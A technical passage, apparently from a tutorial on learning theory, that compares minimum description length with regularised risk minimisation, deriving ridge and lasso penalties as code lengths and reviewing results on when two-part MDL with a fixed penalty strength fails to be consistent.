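In the regression example, this criterion favours one bit per variable, because describing the subset then always takes 20 bits, whereas the code that states the size first can take up to 21.9. But stating the size first saves 8 bits when two variables are enough, and an analyst may well risk using 1.9 more bits for that saving. With infinitely many models, codewords cannot all have the same length, so a two-part code has to favour some models over others.

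Grünwald's 2007 blog post *It's MDL Jim, but not as we know it* acknowledges that practical MDL is partly subjective, but also describes priors that Bayesian theory allows and MDL excludes. In sets of models without a fixed number of parameters, such as histograms with any number of bins, some priors give a Bayesian code that never compresses data from certain distributions in the set, however much data arrives. MDL excludes these priors because the resulting code is not universal.

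Excess code length can differ greatly even among usable priors. In Gaussian process regression, which puts a prior directly on functions, a kernel determines which functions are more probable under the prior. Grünwald reports that with the popular RBF kernel, the excess code length grows only logarithmically with the amount of data if the source is smooth enough, while with many other kernels it grows polynomially.

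### The weight in ridge regression

To derive ridge regression from MDL, assume Gaussian noise with variance σ² in the labels, and give each coefficient bⱼ a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance τ². If ŷᵢ is the prediction for example i, the log-loss and the penalty in nats are

Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / (2σ²) + Σ bⱼ² / (2τ²) + constants

Multiplying by 2σ² and dropping the constants gives

Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + (σ²/τ²) · Σ bⱼ²

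The ridge weight is therefore the noise variance divided by the prior variance.

Suppose a model has a single input whose squared values sum to 20, and least squares gives a coefficient of 1.5. Ridge regression multiplies this coefficient by 20/(20 + σ²/τ²). With τ = 1, increasing σ from 1 to 3 raises the penalty weight σ²/τ² from 1 to 9 and lowers the ridge coefficient from 1.43 to 1.03. Noisier labels provide less evidence about the coefficient, so the prior has more influence.

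An analyst who chose τ = 0.5 would get weights of 4 and 36 instead. Grünwald and Roos use a prior whose variance is proportional to the noise variance, τ² = cσ², which makes the weight 1/c at every noise level. MDL determines the ridge weight only after someone chooses σ and τ, whereas a user of regularised ERM can choose the weight directly. Multiplying the code length by a strength λ multiplies the ridge weight by λ, and using a learning rate η divides it by η.

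### The cost of stating a real number

The derivation treated a prior density as if it gave a code length, but a density does not define a code on its own. A real number has infinitely many digits, and no finite codeword can encode them all. Minus the logarithm of a density can also be negative, and it depends on the units, so re-expressing a coefficient in centimetres instead of metres divides its density by 100 and adds 6.6 bits.

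To get a code, the sender rounds each coefficient to a grid with spacing δ. A grid point has a probability of about δ times the density, so its codeword is log₂(1/δ) bits longer than the negative log₂ of the density. Hansen and Yu, in *Model Selection and the Principle of Minimum Description Length*, make the same correction for real-valued data, where it does not affect the choice of model. For parameters, the correction applies to each coefficient, so it adds more bits to models with more coefficients. The ridge formula therefore needs this correction only when the candidate models have different numbers of coefficients.

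A finer grid lengthens the code for the parameters, but a coarser one makes the rounded model fit worse. Near the best-fitting value, the summed log-loss usually rises in proportion to m times the square of the rounding error. For the mean of a Gaussian with σ = 1, rounding to a grid with spacing δ adds mδ²/24 nats to the log-loss on average, and stating the mean takes ln(1/δ) nats plus a constant. The total is smallest at δ = √(12/m), which is 0.35 for 100 examples and 0.035 for 10,000. With 100 times as much data, the best grid is ten times finer, so the mean takes 3.3 more bits to state.

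In general the best spacing shrinks as 1/√m, and stating k parameters takes

(k/2) · log₂ m bits

plus a term that does not grow with m. (Most authors write n for the sample size, so the usual name is the (k/2) log n formula.) With 1,000 examples, each parameter costs about 5 bits. Roos, in *Minimum Description Length Principle*, notes that adding this penalty to the log-loss of the best fit gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula for choosing between models. If the log-loss rises in proportion to the rounding error instead of its square, the best spacing is of order 1/m and the cost doubles, as Barron, Huang and colleagues (2008), in *MDL, Penalized Likelihood, and Statistical Risk*, point out.

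In 1986 Rissanen proved that, for regular sets of distributions with k parameters, any code needs on average at least about (k/2) log₂ m bits more than a code designed for the true distribution. The bound holds for almost every distribution in the set. Because it applies to any code, the extra bits are not just a side effect of rounding.

In the regression with 20 variables and 1,000 examples, encoding the number of variables chosen, which ones they are, and their coefficients takes 21.9 bits for two variables and 71.7 bits for ten. Most of the difference comes from the coefficients. When the variables far outnumber the examples, encoding which variables were chosen takes more bits than encoding their coefficients. For example, picking 5 variables out of 10,000 takes 59.5 bits, while their coefficients take about 16.6 bits with 100 examples.

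The term that does not grow with m can still be large. In linear regression, it increases without limit towards the edges of the parameter space, as Chatterjee and Barron point out in *Information Theoretic validity of Penalized Likelihood* (2014). They keep it bounded by doubling the main term to k log m and using some of the examples to set up a code for the rest. Their construction needs more examples than variables.

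### When the lasso penalty is a code length

The lasso penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values (their L1 norm). A Laplace prior leads to this penalty, just as a Gaussian prior leads to ridge regression. But the lasso sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and a code that uses 5 bits for every coefficient would need 500 bits for 100 coefficients even if 95 of them were zero.

Chatterjee and Barron describe a code in which zeros are almost free. It rounds the p coefficients to multiples of δ and gives a grid point with an L1 norm of sδ the weight

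(1/2)^(s+1) / (2p)^s

At most (2p)^s grid points have this norm, because each can be reached from zero in s steps, and each step moves one of the p coefficients up or down. The total weight of these points is at most (1/2)^(s+1), and adding this up over all s gives at most 1. The codeword therefore takes

s · log₂(4p) + 1 bits

which is the L1 norm times a constant, plus one bit. With 100 coefficients, each step away from zero costs 8.6 bits. If two coefficients are 3δ and −2δ and the other 98 are zero, the codeword takes 44.2 bits.

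The lasso does not round the coefficients. Chatterjee and Barron therefore call a penalty "codelength valid" if, for every data set, the lowest penalised total over all real-valued coefficients is at least the length of a genuine code for the data. The penalty must cover both the length of the codeword for a nearby grid point and the loss of fit from rounding.

For linear regression with Gaussian noise, scale each variable so that its squares sum to m. Rounding each coefficient at random to one of its two neighbouring grid values, without changing its average, gives an upper limit on the two costs per unit of L1 norm:

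ln(4p)/δ + mδ/(2σ²) nats

A larger δ reduces the first cost and increases the second. At the best δ, the sum is

√(2m · ln 4p) / σ

The L1 penalty is a valid code length if its weight is at least this large and the learner adds a constant of ln 2 nats. For 1,000 examples, 100 variables and σ = 1, the minimum weight is 109.5. If the variables are uncorrelated, the lasso with this weight sets a coefficient to zero whenever its least-squares estimate is smaller in magnitude than 0.11, or about 3.5 standard errors. A threshold this high excludes nearly all irrelevant variables, but it also removes real effects that fall below it.

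A valid code length is useful for compression but, as Chatterjee and Barron point out, does not by itself guarantee low error on new data. Their error bound needs a stronger condition, which counts the length of the model's codeword twice. The bound applies to the Bhattacharyya divergence, which measures how far the fitted distribution is from the true one and never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

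Researchers have shown that the L1 penalty meets this stronger condition in several settings:

- Barron and colleagues studied models in which the logarithm of a density is a weighted sum of bounded functions from a finite list. If q counts each function, its negative and the zero function, a weight of √(2m · ln 2q) is enough, together with a constant of 4 ln 2q. The resulting error bound shrinks roughly as √(ln q / m), so a very long list of functions does little harm.
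- Chatterjee and Barron extended the result to Gaussian graphical models, which describe the dependence between variables by an inverse covariance matrix. The true matrix must not be too close to losing its positive definiteness.
- Kawakita and Takeuchi (2016), in *Minimum Description Length Principle in Supervised Learning with Application to Lasso*, treated linear regression with new, randomly drawn inputs. Earlier results for the lasso in regression had covered only the inputs in the training data. They assume that the linear model is true, the noise variance is known and the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, but the variables may outnumber the examples.

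Kawakita and Takeuchi multiply each coefficient's penalty by the root mean square of its variable, which is equivalent to putting all variables on the same scale first. For fixed inputs, they quote the same minimum weight as in the calculation above. For random inputs and the Bhattacharyya divergence, the minimum weight is about 1.46 times as large when m is large. This raises the minimum in the example from 109.5 to about 160, and the threshold for a coefficient to about 5 standard errors. They also prove that these larger penalties are valid code lengths.

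These conditions are all sufficient, but a lasso with a smaller weight may still predict well. *Finite-Sample Risk Bounds for Maximum Likelihood Estimation with Arbitrary Penalties* gives an inequality that also applies to very small penalties and to fits without a penalty, where the usual two-part bound does not hold.

Some penalties are designed to correspond to a code. *Supervised Feature Selection in Graphs with Path Coding Penalties and Network Flows* (2012) considers variables connected in a graph. It assigns a probability to each step from one variable to the next, which gives every path a code length, and uses these lengths to choose penalty weights that satisfy the Kraft inequality. The penalty is then a code length for the pattern of nonzero coefficients.

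### Codes for a whole set of models

A two-part code always singles out one model. MDL also has codes that represent a whole set of models by a single distribution. A Bayesian mixture code averages over the models, using the prior as weights:

P_mix(data) = Σ π(h) · P(data | h)

For real-valued parameters, an integral over a prior density replaces the sum, and the sender does not have to round them. This code's length is the log-loss case of Yamanishi's extended stochastic complexity, so it is never longer than the two-part code with the same prior.

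Normalised maximum likelihood (NML) needs no prior. It takes the probability that the best-fitting model gives to the data and divides it by the sum of the corresponding probabilities for all possible data sets:

P_nml(data) = max over h of P(data | h) / Σ over all data sets z of [max over h of P(z | h)]

The logarithm of the denominator is the complexity of the set of models. It is also the NML code's regret, which is the same for every data set. No other code has a smaller worst-case regret.

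A luckiness function v lets the learner favour some models within NML:

P_v(data) = max over h of [P(data | h) · v(h)] / Σ over all data sets z of [max over h of P(z | h) · v(h)]

The values of v need not sum to one, but they must be non-negative and the denominator must be finite. There are no other requirements. Grünwald and Roos explain the name by saying that v determines for which data the learner will be "lucky" and get a small regret from a small sample.

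A Bernoulli model gives each label the same probability θ of being 1. For the two labels 00, the best fit is θ = 0, which gives the data a probability of 1. For 01, the best fit is θ = 1/2, which gives a probability of 1/4. The best-fit probabilities of the four possible sequences are 1, 1/4, 1/4 and 1, which add up to 5/2. NML divides each probability by this sum, so it gives 00 a probability of 0.4 and 01 a probability of 0.1.

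The table compares four codes. The two-part code allows θ to be 0, 1/2 or 1, with equal weights. The mixture uses a uniform prior on θ, and the luckiness function is v(θ) = 4θ(1 − θ), which favours values near 1/2.

| Code | Probability of 00 (or 11) | Bits | Probability of 01 (or 10) | Bits | Largest regret, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part | 0.333 | 1.58 | 0.083 | 3.58 | 1.58 |
| Uniform mixture | 0.333 | 1.58 | 0.167 | 2.58 | 1.58 |
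| NML | 0.400 | 1.32 | 0.100 | 3.32 | 1.32 |
| NML with luckiness function | 0.314 | 1.67 | 0.186 | 2.43 | 1.67 |

The probabilities of the two-part code add up to only 5/6, so it wastes some codewords. The luckiness function gives the shortest code for mixed labels but the largest regret for uniform ones. It also changes the estimate of θ. After 00, the value that maximises P(data | θ) · v(θ) is 1/4, while plain maximum likelihood gives 0, which means a 1 can never occur.

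NML has two practical drawbacks. First, the sender must know the number of labels in advance, because the probabilities depend on it. With three labels the denominator is 78/27, and the probability that the sequence starts with 00 is 0.397, compared with 0.4 for two labels. Under the uniform mixture it is 1/3 at any length. Second, the denominator is infinite for many common sets of models. If the mean of a Gaussian can be any real number, every observation has a model that fits it equally well, and there are infinitely many possible observations. Limiting the mean to a range would make the denominator finite, but it is unclear which range to choose. Grünwald and Roos recommend a luckiness function instead. By default, they set aside the first few observations and use the likelihood of those observations as v.

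Luckiness functions also widen the range of penalties that count as MDL. Maximising P(data | h) · v(h) is the same as minimising log-loss plus a penalty of −log v(h). In linear regression with Gaussian noise, a ridge or lasso penalty with any positive weight gives a finite normaliser, so it corresponds to a luckiness function. Grünwald and Roos therefore describe the lasso as a form of MDL without requiring a minimum weight. The minimum weights in the previous section keep the added constant small, whereas the normaliser can add many bits if the penalty's weight is very small.

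Hansen and Yu compared two of these codes by encoding whether two stock-market measures, the daily return and the volatility, had gone up on each of 6,429 trading days. A two-part code, which uses 13 bits for the proportion of rises, needed 6,441 bits for the returns and 5,789 for the volatility. The uniform mixture needed 6,434 and 5,782. The returns were close to coin tosses, so neither code was shorter than the 6,429 bits of uncompressed data. The mixture saves 7 bits in both cases because the two-part code encodes the proportion to a precision of 1/m, when about 1/√m would have been enough.

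The correction code for classifiers A and B, including the number of errors, is exactly as long as a mixture code with a uniform prior on the error rate. With NML instead, the unknown error rate adds 5.3 bits to m · H(k/m) for 1,000 labels. The totals are then 494.3 bits for A and 491.2 bits for B, so MDL still selects B.

For large samples, the choice between these codes often matters little. *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling* (Barron, Rissanen and Yu, 1998) shows that NML, mixture and predictive codes reach the same optimal length up to terms that vanish as the data grow. For smooth sets with k parameters, all three codes have a leading penalty of (k/2) log₂ m.

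A learner can use these codes to choose between sets of models, such as a fair coin and a coin with unknown bias. With NML, the learner chooses the set that minimises the log-loss of the best fit plus the complexity of the set, which is again a penalised sum. But the learner does not then have to choose a single value of θ. After 00, the uniform mixture predicts that the next label will be 1 with probability 1/4, which is an average over all values of θ. Adding up the log-losses of such predictions gives a prequential code. These averages can lie outside the original set, as the mixture of three classifiers did, and regularised ERM can return one only if the set of predictors includes it.

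### Penalties without a code

Regularised ERM allows a wider choice of penalties than MDL, including penalties that don't measure complexity. For example, a hospital could penalise a diagnostic model by the price of the blood tests it requires. If the set of models is finite, the hospital can convert these prices into code lengths, but it must choose how many bits to assign to each dollar.

Other penalties have no corresponding code for models. One is a penalty on real-valued coefficients that levels off for large coefficients, which statisticians use to avoid shrinking large effects. Its weights sum to infinity on any evenly spaced, unbounded grid. Another is the adaptive lasso, which divides each coefficient's penalty by the size of a first estimate from the same data. The receiver has the inputs but not the labels, so it cannot compute that estimate or work out the code. Regularised ERM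 also allows the penalty to be multiplied by zero, which leaves plain ERM.

People often use "regularisation" more broadly for any change to training that reduces overfitting, even if it adds no penalty to the loss. One example is early stopping, which ends the optimisation before the training loss reaches its minimum. In the ridge example with one input, suppose training starts from a coefficient of zero and each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 1.5. After five steps the coefficient is 1.01, the same as with a ridge weight of 9.7. With several coefficients, the gaps usually close at different rates, and no single ridge weight gives the same result. A receiver without the labels cannot repeat the training, so the number of steps is not enough to describe the model.

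Dropout switches off randomly chosen inputs or units at each training step. If a linear regression applies dropout to its inputs and scales up the remaining ones to compensate, the average squared error equals the ordinary squared error plus a ridge penalty. This penalty multiplies each squared coefficient by a factor proportional to the sum of squares of its input. It corresponds to a Gaussian prior that depends only on the inputs, so a receiver who has the inputs can use it. In a network with hidden layers, dropout does not in general reduce to a fixed penalty on the weights.

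| Choice | Regularised ERM | MDL |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on a finite set of models | Any | Any, after adding a constant |
| Penalty on an infinite set | Any | Only if the weights 2^(−penalty), or the NML denominator, have a finite sum |
| Ridge weight | Any, including zero | σ²/τ², with τ chosen by the learner |
| Lasso weight | Any, including zero | At least √(2m · ln 4p)/σ for the two-part code above; any positive weight with a luckiness function |
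| Cost per parameter | Any | About ½ log₂ m bits for smooth models |
| Penalty that depends on the labels | Yes | Not in a two-part code |
| Prediction by averaging over models | Only if the set contains the average | Yes, with a mixture code |
| Early stopping and dropout | Yes, in the broad sense of regularisation | Only where an equivalent code exists |

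## What happens when the strength is fixed at one

Plain two-part MDL fixes λ at 1, so a learner who has chosen a loss and a code for the models has no weight left to tune. Regularised ERM does not fix λ. For classification, a standard way to derive it is to prove an upper bound on each classifier's error on new data, then pick the classifier with the lowest bound. This derivation can use the same code for classifiers as MDL, but it leads to a much heavier penalty. On some data sources, MDL's lighter penalty gives a higher error, however many examples the learner has.

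### The Occam bound

Take one classifier h, fixed before anyone sees the data. Let e(h) be its error rate on new data and ê(h) its error rate on m independent training examples. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the training error is misleadingly low:

P(e(h) > ê(h) + ε) ≤ exp(−2mε²)

With 1,000 examples, the chance that a given classifier has a gap above 0.05 is at most exp(−5), or about 0.7%. Among a million classifiers, thousands could have a gap that large, so the 0.7% bound does not apply to whichever one looks best on those examples.

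The solution is to give each classifier its own margin and to divide the risk of failure among them according to the code. Suppose the learner accepts a total risk δ, such as 5%, and allots h the share δ · 2^(−L(h)), where L(h) is its code length in bits. Setting exp(−2mε²) equal to this share and solving for ε gives the margin for h. The chance that at least one classifier exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the shares (the union bound), and the Kraft inequality keeps that sum at or below δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the set therefore satisfies

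e(h) ≤ ê(h) + √[(L(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)]

Grünwald and Langford call this the Occam's Razor bound and credit it to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues. It holds for infinite sets of classifiers and any relationship between inputs and labels, as long as the examples are independent. The structural risk minimisation rule that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call MDL chooses the classifier that minimises the right-hand side of the bound.

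For classifiers A (20 bits, 100 errors) and B (120 bits, 70 errors), a risk of 5% gives

- A: 0.10 + 0.092, or about 0.19
- B: 0.07 + 0.208, or about 0.28

The rule selects A, whereas plain MDL selected B. These figures are guaranteed upper bounds on the error rather than estimates of it, so B may still have the lower error on new data. However, the learner can rule out an error above 0.19 for A but not for B.

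### From a square root to a strength of order √m

Multiplying the bound by m expresses its penalty as a number of errors. Without the confidence term, this penalty is √(m · L(h) · ln 2 / 2). A code length of 20 bits counts as 83 errors when m is 1,000 and 833 errors when m is 100,000. In plain MDL, with an error rate near 0.1, the same 20 bits count as about 6 errors at either sample size. The bound's penalty grows as √m because chance differences between training error and true error, counted in errors, grow at that rate.

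To find the corresponding λ, compare the cost of one more bit of model. Under the square-root penalty it is √(m · ln 2 / (8 · L(h))) errors. Under the MDL rule with strength λ it is λ divided by log₂((1 − ê)/ê), the number of bits that one error adds to the data term. The two agree when

λ = log₂((1 − ê)/ê) · √(m · ln 2 / (8 · L(h)))

For classifier A this is about 6.6, and with a hundred times as many examples it would be 66. No single λ reproduces the square root exactly, because the penalty per bit falls as models get longer. But the matching λ grows as √m at every length.

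The table gives the total λ · L(h) + m · H(ê) for the two classifiers at several strengths.

| λ | A, bits | B, bits | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 469.0 | 365.9 | B |
| 0.5 | 479.0 | 425.9 | B |
| 1 | 489.0 | 485.9 | B |
| 1.1 | 491.0 | 497.9 | A |
| 5.8 | 585.0 | 1,061.9 | A |
| 31.6 | 1,101.0 | 4,157.9 | A |

The selection changes at λ ≈ 1.03, so plain MDL, with λ = 1, only narrowly selects B. The last row uses λ = √1000, rounded to 31.6. Even A does badly there, since a classifier that takes 1 bit to state and is right half the time would beat it with a total of 1,032 bits. "Of order √m" specifies how λ should grow with the sample size, but not its value at any particular m.

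### One good classifier among many poor ones

Grünwald and Langford proved in 2004 that fixing λ = 1 can do harm, and published a fuller version in 2007. They constructed a data source on which two-part MDL keeps choosing a poor classifier however large the sample becomes. A heavier penalty gives a better guarantee, but that alone would not have proved that λ = 1 does harm.

The label is a fair coin toss. The input is an infinite sequence of bits, and each classifier outputs a different one. The first classifier is good, with error rate μ, and all the others are poor, with the same higher error rate μ′. The poor classifiers make mistakes only on "hard" examples, which occur with probability 2μ′. On a hard example, each poor classifier's bit is an independent fair coin toss.

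The construction also needs a code that uses little more than log₂ k bits for the classifier numbered k. One such code puts the classifiers into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and identifies each classifier by its block and its position within that block. A classifier in the block of size 2^a takes a + log₂(a(a + 1)) bits.

Suppose μ = 0.1, μ′ = 0.2 and m = 1,000. About 400 of the examples are hard. Each poor classifier gets all 400 right with probability 2^(−400), so one of the first 2^400 or so probably does. Stating that classifier takes about 417 bits, and it makes no errors on the training data, so no bits are needed for corrections. The good classifier makes about 100 errors, which take 469 bits to encode. MDL typically selects the poor classifier because the total is about 50 bits shorter, even though its error on new data is 0.2 instead of 0.1.

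More data makes the mistake more certain. With 10,000 examples the poor classifier's total is about 4,024 bits and the good one's is about 4,690. In general the poor classifier needs about 2μ′ bits per example and the good one H(μ), so MDL chooses wrongly whenever

μ′ < H(μ)/2

The theorem is that for any best error μ between 0 and 1/2, and any μ′ from μ up to (but not including) H(μ)/2, there is a data source on which MDL's error equals μ′ with probability approaching one. For large m, the probability of any other outcome is at most 3 · exp(−2√m). The gap between μ′ and μ can be as large as 0.16, which happens near μ = 0.2.

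The square-root rule avoids this error with the same code and data. If the good classifier has a codeword of 3.3 bits, its bound at m = 1,000 and 95% confidence is about 0.15, while the lucky classifier's bound is 0.38. Grünwald and Langford prove that this rule, with δ = 1/m, is consistent for every data source and every code that includes all the classifiers.

Three features of the result rule out easy explanations:

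- MDL fails here even by its own loss. Among the single classifiers with a flip probability, the good one also has the lowest expected log-loss on new data. In the earlier example with three classifiers and their mixture, by contrast, minimising log-loss was itself the wrong aim.
- The code need not be a bad guess about which classifier is best. The result still holds if someone first draws the best classifier at random from the prior and then generates the data to suit it.
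- Averaging does not remove the problem. Grünwald and Langford prove that a full Bayesian mixture can also remain inconsistent, with an error of up to nearly 0.26 when the best classifier has 0.2.

The mixture's error rate has a simple upper limit. Whenever the mixture predicts the wrong label, it has given the true label a probability of at most one half, and so loses at least one bit. Its total log-loss is at most that of the good classifier, plus the length of that classifier's codeword and a small term for the unknown error rate, or about m · H(μ) bits. It therefore makes at most about H(μ) mistakes per example. At μ = 0.1 that limit is 0.47, which is hardly better than guessing.

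The choice of code affects the size of the gap. If the classifier numbered k takes d · log₂ k bits, the condition becomes μ′ < H(μ)/(2d). The code that uses 2 log₂ k + 1 bits for the whole number k has d = 2, and this argument then produces a failure only if μ is below about 0.16. Doubling the code lengths has nearly the same effect as setting λ to 2.

### The worst-case error at every strength

Zhu and Srebro answered it for the rule that minimises

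λ · L(h) + log₂(m choose k)

where k is the number of training errors and may not exceed m/2. They suppose that the best classifier has error μ and a codeword of fixed length, and ask how high the error of the selected classifier can remain as m grows, over all codes and all data sources. They found the exact answer for every fixed λ. For λ up to 1, the worst-case limit is

1 − 2^(−H(μ)/λ)

For λ above 1, it is the value q between 0 and 1/2 that solves

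−(λ − 1) · log₂[q^s + (1 − q)^s] = H(μ), where s = λ/(λ − 1)

(This is an algebraic simplification of their formula.) The table gives some values.

| λ | Best error 0.01 | Best error 0.10 | Best error 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

When λ = 1 and the best error is 0.10, the upper limit is 0.28, compared with the 0.23 that Grünwald and Langford's construction reaches. The upper limit is the first for two-part MDL, since Grünwald and Langford had proved one only for the Bayesian mixture.

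For λ ≥ 1, the worst-case limiting error stays below one half whenever the best error μ does, so the selected classifier still beats guessing. But the ratio of the worst-case error to the best error grows without bound as μ approaches zero. At λ = 1, the ratio is 2.8 at μ = 0.10 and 5.4 at μ = 0.01. For λ below 1, the worst-case error stays below one half only if H(μ) < λ, which at λ = 0.5 means a best error below 0.11.

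Raising λ from 1 to 2 removes more than half of the worst-case excess at all three error rates in the table. Raising it from 5 to 10 removes much less. No fixed λ brings the excess to zero.

### The upper bound and the matching example

The upper bound starts from a sharper version of the Occam bound, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two error rates:

D(p‖q) = p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

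With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

D(ê(h)‖e(h)) ≤ [L(h) + log₂((m + 1)/δ)] / m

At 95% confidence, this limits the errors of A and B to about 0.18 and 0.23, respectively. These limits are tighter than those from Hoeffding's inequality but give the same ranking.

Zhu and Srebro apply this inequality to the selected classifier, multiply both sides by λ and add H(ê). Apart from a term that vanishes as m grows, the right-hand side is now the quantity that the rule minimises, divided by m. It can therefore be no larger than the same quantity for the best classifier. That quantity approaches H(μ), because the best classifier's codeword has a fixed length and is spread over more and more examples. In the limit, the selected classifier must satisfy

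λ · D(ê‖e) + H(ê) ≤ H(μ)

The training error ê of the selected classifier is not fixed in advance, so the proof uses the value that permits the largest error on new data, e. For λ ≤ 1 that value is zero. Since D(0‖e) = −log₂(1 − e), the condition becomes −λ · log₂(1 − e) ≤ H(μ), which rearranges to the first formula. For λ > 1 the value is above zero. At λ = 2 and μ = 0.10, it is about 0.04, and the largest e is 0.17.

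To show that the error can be this high, Zhu and Srebro simplify the earlier construction. Each classifier again outputs its own bit, but there are no hard and easy examples. Given the label, all the bits are independent. The good classifier's bit is wrong with probability μ, and each of the others is wrong with probability q. A poor classifier matches all m labels with probability (1 − q)^m, so roughly the first (1 − q)^(−m) classifiers include one that does. Identifying it takes about log₂(1/(1 − q)) bits per example. For q = 0.25 this is 0.415 bits, less than the 0.469 bits per example that the good classifier needs when μ = 0.10. In Grünwald and Langford's construction, a poor classifier with an error of 0.25 would need 0.5 bits per example, which is more than the good classifier needs.

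The same quantities show which classifiers λ = 1 guards against. Suppose a search through many classifiers with error q turns up one with a training error of only p. Stating its position takes about m · D(p‖q) bits. Compared with a typical classifier of the same kind, it shortens the data term by m · (H(q) − H(p)) bits. The saving exceeds the cost by

m · (q − p) · log₂((1 − q)/q) bits

When q = 1/2, the logarithm is zero, so the penalty and the saving cancel. Plain MDL's penalty is exactly large enough to stop classifiers that only guess from winning by luck. For mediocre classifiers, which are right more often than not, the saving is larger than the penalty, and a long enough list of them will contain one that beats the good classifier.

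### Strengths that change with the sample size

Since no fixed λ is consistent in the worst case, λ has to grow with m. For any λ above 1, Zhu and Srebro prove that the expected error exceeds the best error by at most a constant times

[1/λ + λ · (L(h*) + log₂ m)/m + √((log₂ m)³/m)] / (1 − 2μ)

where h* is the best classifier. The first term is the price of too little regularisation and the second the price of too much. Both vanish if λ grows without bound but more slowly than m/log m. The sum is smallest, up to constants, at

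λ = √(m / (L(h*) + log₂ m))

For a best classifier of 20 bits and 1,000 examples, this is 5.8, close to the 6.6 that the square-root penalty gives. L(h*) is unknown, but any λ proportional to √m gives an excess that shrinks as 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors.

A very wide range of strengths works for large samples. At a million examples, m/log₂ m is about 50,000, so λ = 30 and λ = 3,000 can both belong to sequences that converge. They may perform very differently at that sample size, and consistency alone gives no reason to prefer either.

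Outside the range, the rule can fail badly in either direction. If λ shrinks towards zero, the error can approach 1 in the worst case, which is worse than guessing. A classifier that is wrong 99% of the time could match 1,000 labels by luck, and although it would take about 6,644 bits to state which classifier did, those bits add little to the penalty when λ is near zero.

If λ exceeds 10m, the data no longer affect the choice of classifier. Zhu and Srebro use two classifiers with prior weights of 0.1 and 0.9, where the one with weight 0.1 is better. Their codewords differ in length by log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, so the penalties differ by more than 31.7m bits, while the data terms can differ by at most m bits. The rule therefore always selects the classifier with weight 0.9, whose error can be anything below one half.

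The results leave a gap between m/log m and 10m, but the example with two classifiers shows a milder failure for any λ proportional to m. The rule selects the favourite whenever (λ/m) · 3.17 is more than the difference between the two entropies. With λ/m = 0.01, it chooses a classifier with an error of 0.11 over one with an error of 0.10 at any sample size.

This matters for programs that average the loss, where a constant penalty weight is equivalent to a λ proportional to m. Keeping a weight that was tuned on a small data set leads towards too much regularisation as the data grow. Fixing λ = 1 in the summed form has the opposite problem of too little regularisation. A λ of order √m corresponds to a weight proportional to 1/√m in the averaged form.

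### When the model is well specified

All of these failures at a fixed λ depend on misspecification. The code for corrections assumes that the input contains no information about the label beyond the classifier's output, but in Zhu and Srebro's example the rest of the input is highly informative. A majority vote of many poor classifiers would almost always be right, but the set contains only single classifiers.

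A more ordinary violation can make MDL fail in the same way. Grünwald and Langford describe a variant in which the good classifier is the best possible one, so using the other bits would not improve on it. It makes errors only on hard examples. The only false assumption in this variant is that all inputs are equally difficult.

If the set does contain the true distribution, λ = 1 is consistent. The classical result is by Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, who studied estimators that minimise a total description length. They introduced the index of resolvability, which measures how well a code can describe the true distribution p at a given sample size. The original paper misprinted the formula in one place, and Barron and Cover (1991), in *Correction to "Minimum Complexity Density Estimation"*, give it as

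R_m(p) = min over q of [L(q)/m + D(p‖q)]

The minimum runs over the distributions q that have codewords. A q with a longer codeword can still give the minimum if it is close enough to p. If p itself has a codeword of 20 bits, the index is at most 0.02 bits per example for m = 1,000, and it falls in proportion to 1/m. If p has no codeword but the set contains ever better approximations to it, the index still approaches zero, though more slowly. Barron and Cover proved that the index bounds both the rate at which minimum complexity estimators converge and the number of extra bits in the description.

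According to Grünwald and Langford, consistency in the well-specified case holds under very weak conditions for any code that does not change with m. The choice of code then affects only how quickly the learner converges. In a misspecified set, the choice can also determine whether the learner is consistent.

Consistency at λ = 1 means that the error approaches μ for each particular code and data source, but the number of examples this takes has no upper bound that holds for all of them. At any sample size, the expected error is still clearly above μ for some well-specified sources. Zhu and Srebro show that the worst-case error over all such sources, computed separately for each sample size m, stays above μ in the limit but does not exceed 2μ(1 − μ). For μ = 0.10, that upper limit is 0.18, compared with 0.28 when the set may be misspecified.

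Proofs that give a rate for all codes and sources at once use a multiplier above one. Zhang (2006), in *From ε-Entropy to KL-Entropy*, analyses estimators that minimise log-loss plus λ times a complexity term, with two-part codes as a special case. For λ > 1, a suitable choice of the free parameters in Zhang's general bound gives

expected divergence from the truth ≤ λ/(λ − 1) · min over q of [λ · L(q)/m + D(p‖q)]

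The minimum on the right is the index of resolvability with the code length multiplied by λ. The divergence on the left is related to the Bhattacharyya divergence, and its exact form depends on λ. The factor λ/(λ − 1) is 2 at λ = 2 and 11 at λ = 1.1, and it grows without bound as λ decreases to 1. Chatterjee and Barron's error bound for the lasso, which counts the model's codeword twice, corresponds to λ = 2.

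This bound does not conflict with the finding that λ = 2 is inconsistent for classification. If the set contains the true distribution, D(p‖q) can be zero, and the right-hand side goes to zero as m grows. If the set does not contain it, the smallest D(p‖q) is positive, and the bound guarantees only that the estimate's divergence is within a constant factor of that minimum, so the selected classifier may still be poor.

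A multiplier slightly above one therefore protects a learner who believes the model is correct, with little downside. At λ = 2, each bit of model description is penalised twice as heavily as at λ = 1, and the learner gets a guarantee at every sample size. A learner who doubts the model needs a λ that grows with the sample size.

### Is the example unnatural?

Several people told Grünwald and Langford that their learning problem was "unnatural". They answered that it is unclear what "unnatural" means. They agreed that nobody is likely to meet exactly this problem in practice, but said that related effects may occur in more practical settings, and cited a regression example that Bertrand Clarke published in 2004. They called for research into which kinds of misspecification are harmful, and were not trying to show that Bayesian inference is bad.

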